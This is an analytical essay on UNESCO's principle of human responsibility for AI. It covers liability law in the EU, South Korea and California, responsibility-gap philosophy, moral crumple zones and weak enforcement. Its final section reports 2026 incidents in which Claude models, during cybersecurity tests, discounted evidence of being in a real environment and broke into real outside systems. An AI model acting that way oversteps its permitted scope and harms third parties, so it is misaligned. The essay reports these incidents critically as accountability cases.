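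External checks are rarer still. Only 9% of companies report controls against bias, and 2% of those, or about five companies in the whole sample, mention a third-party audit.

The figures on complaints concern employees. For users, the study reports that 16% of companies let them ask for the deletion of their data and stop AI systems from processing it. This right is useful, but it does not reverse a refused loan or compensate the applicant.

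Vodafone is one of the companies that provide more detail. It has an AI Governance Board of senior leaders, who are responsible for strategy, policy and dealing with threats, and a Responsible AI Office that helps ensure compliance. Outsiders can therefore see which part of the company should answer for its AI systems. However, the study's case studies rely on information that the companies supplied and the researchers did not independently verify.

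A company's public documents may not reflect what it does in practice. Some of the 84.6% of companies that did not disclose a named person in charge of every AI system may still have one, and a company may publish a policy that its staff ignore. The sample also leans towards large companies, which probably makes the overall results look better than they should, because 16.4% of the largest companies reported independent AI ethics resources, against 6% of the smallest.

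The study contains little evidence that the Recommendation influences companies. Only 13% claim to follow any formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% cite the European Union's AI Act, 12% a framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 10% international technical standards. UNESCO's Recommendation was an option but was not in the top three, so at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies cited it. Nearly half of the companies citing the AI Act operate outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO infer that companies are much more likely to follow a framework that has legal force.

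### Liability laws

In October 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, a major reform of the kind paragraph 68 calls for. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

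The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant records once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules give companies a reason to keep the records that paragraph 43 calls for. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full sum from any of them and leave them to divide it.

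However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It would suit a claim by a patient who received an overdose from an AI-controlled insulin pump. But the claimant whose benefit stopped could not use it to recover the missing payments or the cost of losing her home, because these are purely financial losses. She would have to rely on national law, and might have to prove that the agency or vendor was at fault.

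In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault, which in some countries can cover financial loss. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

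The surviving product-liability directive is hard to credit to UNESCO, because the European Commission published an evaluation of the old rules in 2018 and its expert group recommended changes for AI in 2019, two years before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI systems to arrange human oversight, manage risks and document their safety measures. These duties resemble those in paragraph 43, and the government can impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). But the act creates no special right to compensation, so victims must rely on general civil law or the Product Liability Act. The latter defines products as movable goods, and lawyers disagree about whether that definition covers standalone software.

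California has adopted a rule that closely matches the principle's central idea, though the statute, Assembly Bill 316, does not mention UNESCO. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot answer a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still make other arguments, including that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. A court would therefore still have to decide how much the developer, the vendor and the user each owed.

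## Can responsibility always be traced to someone, and who would enforce it?

Critics raise four main objections to the idea that someone can always answer for an AI system: nobody may deserve blame for what a learning system does, responsibility may be spread across so many people that it means little, the wrong person may be held responsible, and there may be no authority to enforce responsibility. Only the last objection comes from people writing about UNESCO's text. The others come from philosophers and social scientists who wrote before 2021 or about automation in general, but their arguments apply directly to the word "always" in paragraph 42.

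### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly be blamed. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by explaining how the machine will behave. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

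Matthias thought that machine learning broke this arrangement. In one example, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The elevator has changed its own settings since installation to suit the building's traffic. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but cannot predict how long a particular passenger will wait. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so their errors are part of how they work and not a manufacturing fault. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

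*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. No user, developer or deployer fully controls an agent, so it is hard to blame any one of them.

Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of wrongdoing, partly solves this problem. Under the French Civil Code, the owner of an animal must pay for the damage it does, even if it has escaped and whether or not the owner foresaw the harm. Legislators could apply the same rule to the manufacturer or operator of an AI system, so that victims of unforeseeable errors would be compensated.

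Strict liability doesn't make anyone blameworthy. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure, she is not to blame. In some countries her insurer would still have to pay the people she hit. Paragraph 42 treats liability and blame together, but by passing a law a legislature can guarantee only that someone is liable.

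The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability but could still leave a responsibility gap. Matthias imagined a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child. Under the directive, a court would have to consider the robot's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. However, the manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned had removed that defence.

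*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes five kinds of responsibility gap. These gaps need different remedies, and there may be no remedy for one of them.

| Gap | What is missing | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Someone to pay damages | Strict liability, compulsory insurance |
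| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm in public | A legal duty to investigate and publish |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent harm | A law or contract that assigns the duty in advance |
| Virtue | People disposed to take responsibility | Training and professional norms |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Nothing, unless a human was at fault |

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, as Danaher summarises him, argues that if someone can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If nobody can, and machines are not fitting targets of blame, he argues that the demand for someone to blame was mistaken. This may resolve the philosophical puzzle, but it doesn't support UNESCO's wording, because it accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame. *Mele's Digital Zygote* adds a practical worry that debugging a faulty neural network, though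 a sensible response to harm, does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

A better reply is to look at the earlier decision to build or use the system. Sven Nyholm compares AI systems to people working under supervision, whose supervisor can be responsible for what they do without controlling each act. One of Matthias's own examples supports this. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which means more false alarms. They know that some healthy patients will get a false diagnosis, though not which ones. A patient can therefore ask them whether they chose a reasonable rate of false alarms and warned the clinic. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise its dangers.

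This covers many of the errors AI systems make, because developers know their products sometimes fail, but it does not cover a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected from a system tested and used with care.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will feel the burden whichever she chooses, and handing the choice to a machine could spare her some of it if others stop looking for a person to blame. UNESCO takes the opposite view in paragraph 36, that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. A hospital that installed such a machine would still have to answer for the rule it had accepted for ranking patients.

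The principle therefore works as a rule about who pays and who explains, but "always" is too strong a claim about blame. There is still a practical reason to insist on human responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports how people in the United States, Japan and Germany responded to a case in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved.

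### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, fear that responsibility for AI agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". *Find the Gap* attributes part of the problem to modern organisations, where the people who work with an AI system rarely have a role that makes them answerable to those it harms.

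UNESCO's definition of AI actors is open to the objection that responsibility cannot always be traced to someone, because it includes end-users. Paragraph 69 also lists insurers, lawyers and representatives of civil society as AI actors. Under paragraph 7, the Recommendation aims to help stakeholders take "shared responsibility", and a vendor facing a complaint could cite that phrase to shift blame to everyone else.

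Sharing responsibility among more people does not by itself reduce anyone's guilt. A bank robber is no less guilty because someone else drove the getaway car. Damages are different because they are a fixed sum that someone has to divide. Suppose ten AI actors contributed equally to a loss of 100,000, and four are bankrupt or untraceable. If the victim must collect each share separately, she recovers 60,000. If each actor is liable for the whole loss, she can collect all 100,000 from one solvent company, which can then pursue the others for their shares.

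Courts have also held defendants liable without proof of which one caused the harm. In 2002 Britain's House of Lords heard claims from workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos and who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the judges held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women sue the makers of a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, even if they could not identify which company had made the pills. Each company found liable would pay according to its share of the market.

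Judges developed these rules for unusual cases, and most people harmed by AI systems cannot count on them. But legislators could use similar rules to solve the compensation problem. UNESCO's standard, "corresponding to their role", could then govern how the companies divide the cost after one of them has paid the victim.

The reply is less successful on blame. Ten engineers may each make a defensible choice, and the choices may combine into a dangerous product. Their employer, which is also an AI actor, can answer for the product as a whole. But if one company builds an agent, a second hosts it and a third supplies its tools, perhaps no organisation was in a position to see the danger.

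### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility may be easy to trace to someone and still fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the system and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

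One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

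A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so.

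In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to US safety investigators, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber, while the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring a machine that usually needed no help, which people do badly.

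Limiting responsibility to each actor's role and keeping records under paragraph 43 offer some protection against scapegoating, but UNESCO sets no minimum level of control that a person must have to be held responsible. Its preference for human oversight can even make scapegoating easier, because an organisation that adds a "final human determination" to satisfy paragraph 26 also adds someone who could be blamed, such as the caseworker with forty seconds to confirm a stopped benefit.

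A fairer rule would hold the last person in the chain responsible only if they had the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Otherwise, whoever designed the job should be responsible. Governments could write this rule into law or into their contracts with vendors, but the Recommendation has no provision for this, so it only partly addresses Elish's objection.

### Standards without sanctions

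Even a perfect rule for tracing responsibility needs someone to enforce it. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thought by 2023 that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Journalists raised concerns about the Recommendation's non-binding status when UNESCO presented it in November 2021. According to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. Their reply might explain why states adopted the text, but it doesn't address what happens if they ignore it. IPS also noted that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, which the text rules out.

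Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, objected to vague wording as well. States and businesses should take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems, but UNESCO does not explain what these are, so a government can define its own duties and is unlikely to fail to meet them. Kaushik also asked whether a data protection authority could properly oversee an independent court's use of AI, as paragraph 62 seems to suggest.

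Others distrust voluntary AI ethics in general. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, calls the guidelines that multiplied around 2018 "toothless". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found responsibility in 60 of 84 sets of AI guidelines, but interpretations of the principles varied widely. Private companies had produced 19 of the 84, and Jobin and colleagues noted a concern that companies were using such documents to avoid regulation. This criticism fits UNESCO's text less well, because governments negotiated it and it recommends that they legislate.

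Governments must report to UNESCO at regular intervals, as the Polish National Commission for UNESCO explains, but a bad report can at most embarrass them.

A better defense of the Recommendation is that voluntary standards can shape binding law. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes the Recommendation among the UN frameworks that "laid the foundation" for AI governance based on human rights.

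Voluntary texts have shaped binding law before. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary text from 2011, influenced a 2017 French law that requires large companies to look for and prevent human-rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU's AI Act took much of its definition of an AI system from the OECD's voluntary principles. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance that prepares the way for a binding regional instrument.

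The evidence for UNESCO's own text is weaker. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. The law professor Yuval Shany analyses it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution's preamble cites UNESCO's work alongside human-rights treaties, and supports accountability, "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies". The resolution also calls for due diligence and impact assessment, as paragraph 43 of UNESCO's text does.

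But the Council's resolutions do not bind states either, so UNESCO's voluntary text has so far helped to produce another voluntary text. According to Shany, this resolution calls on states to take "appropriate measures" against harm to human rights, a phrase Kaushik had criticised almost five years earlier. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted in May 2024, is a harder test of UNESCO's influence because it is a treaty. Countries that ratify it must have measures to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights. Its explanatory report lists the Recommendation among the documents that inspired the drafters, so UNESCO can claim some influence. But the report also lists the OECD's principles, and the negotiators took their definition of an AI system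 from the OECD. In 2019, two years before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, the Council of Europe had already set up a committee to study a legal framework for AI.

The treaty is binding but also limited. It needs five ratifications to take effect, exempts national security activities, and lets each country choose how to address risks from private companies. It creates no fines and no court to hear complaints.

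Soft standards can also spread bad ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that governments will carry this omission into their policies. Resolution 63/15 cites both that report and UNESCO's work, so legislators who use the resolution as a guide could adopt either approach.

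### The 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

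The responsibility gap Matthias describes is small here, even though the tests were supposed to stay inside a simulation. Anthropic built the models, and people set them to attack computer systems without properly isolating the tests. Anyone running a hacking test can foresee that an open internet connection might lead to real targets. The AI actors were Anthropic and whoever configured and ran the tests, while the owners of the outside systems were victims. Calling the models reckless does not reduce Anthropic's responsibility. It would also be unfair to put all the blame for the configuration error on one engineer, because an organisation that tests dangerous abilities should expect such mistakes and have a second barrier.

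Anthropic answered for the incidents by publishing an explanation, but a company cannot hold itself accountable. In early December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed incidents of its own. The Commission can fine them under the EU's AI Act, not under UNESCO's text. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could establish which company was responsible and still be unable to penalise it.
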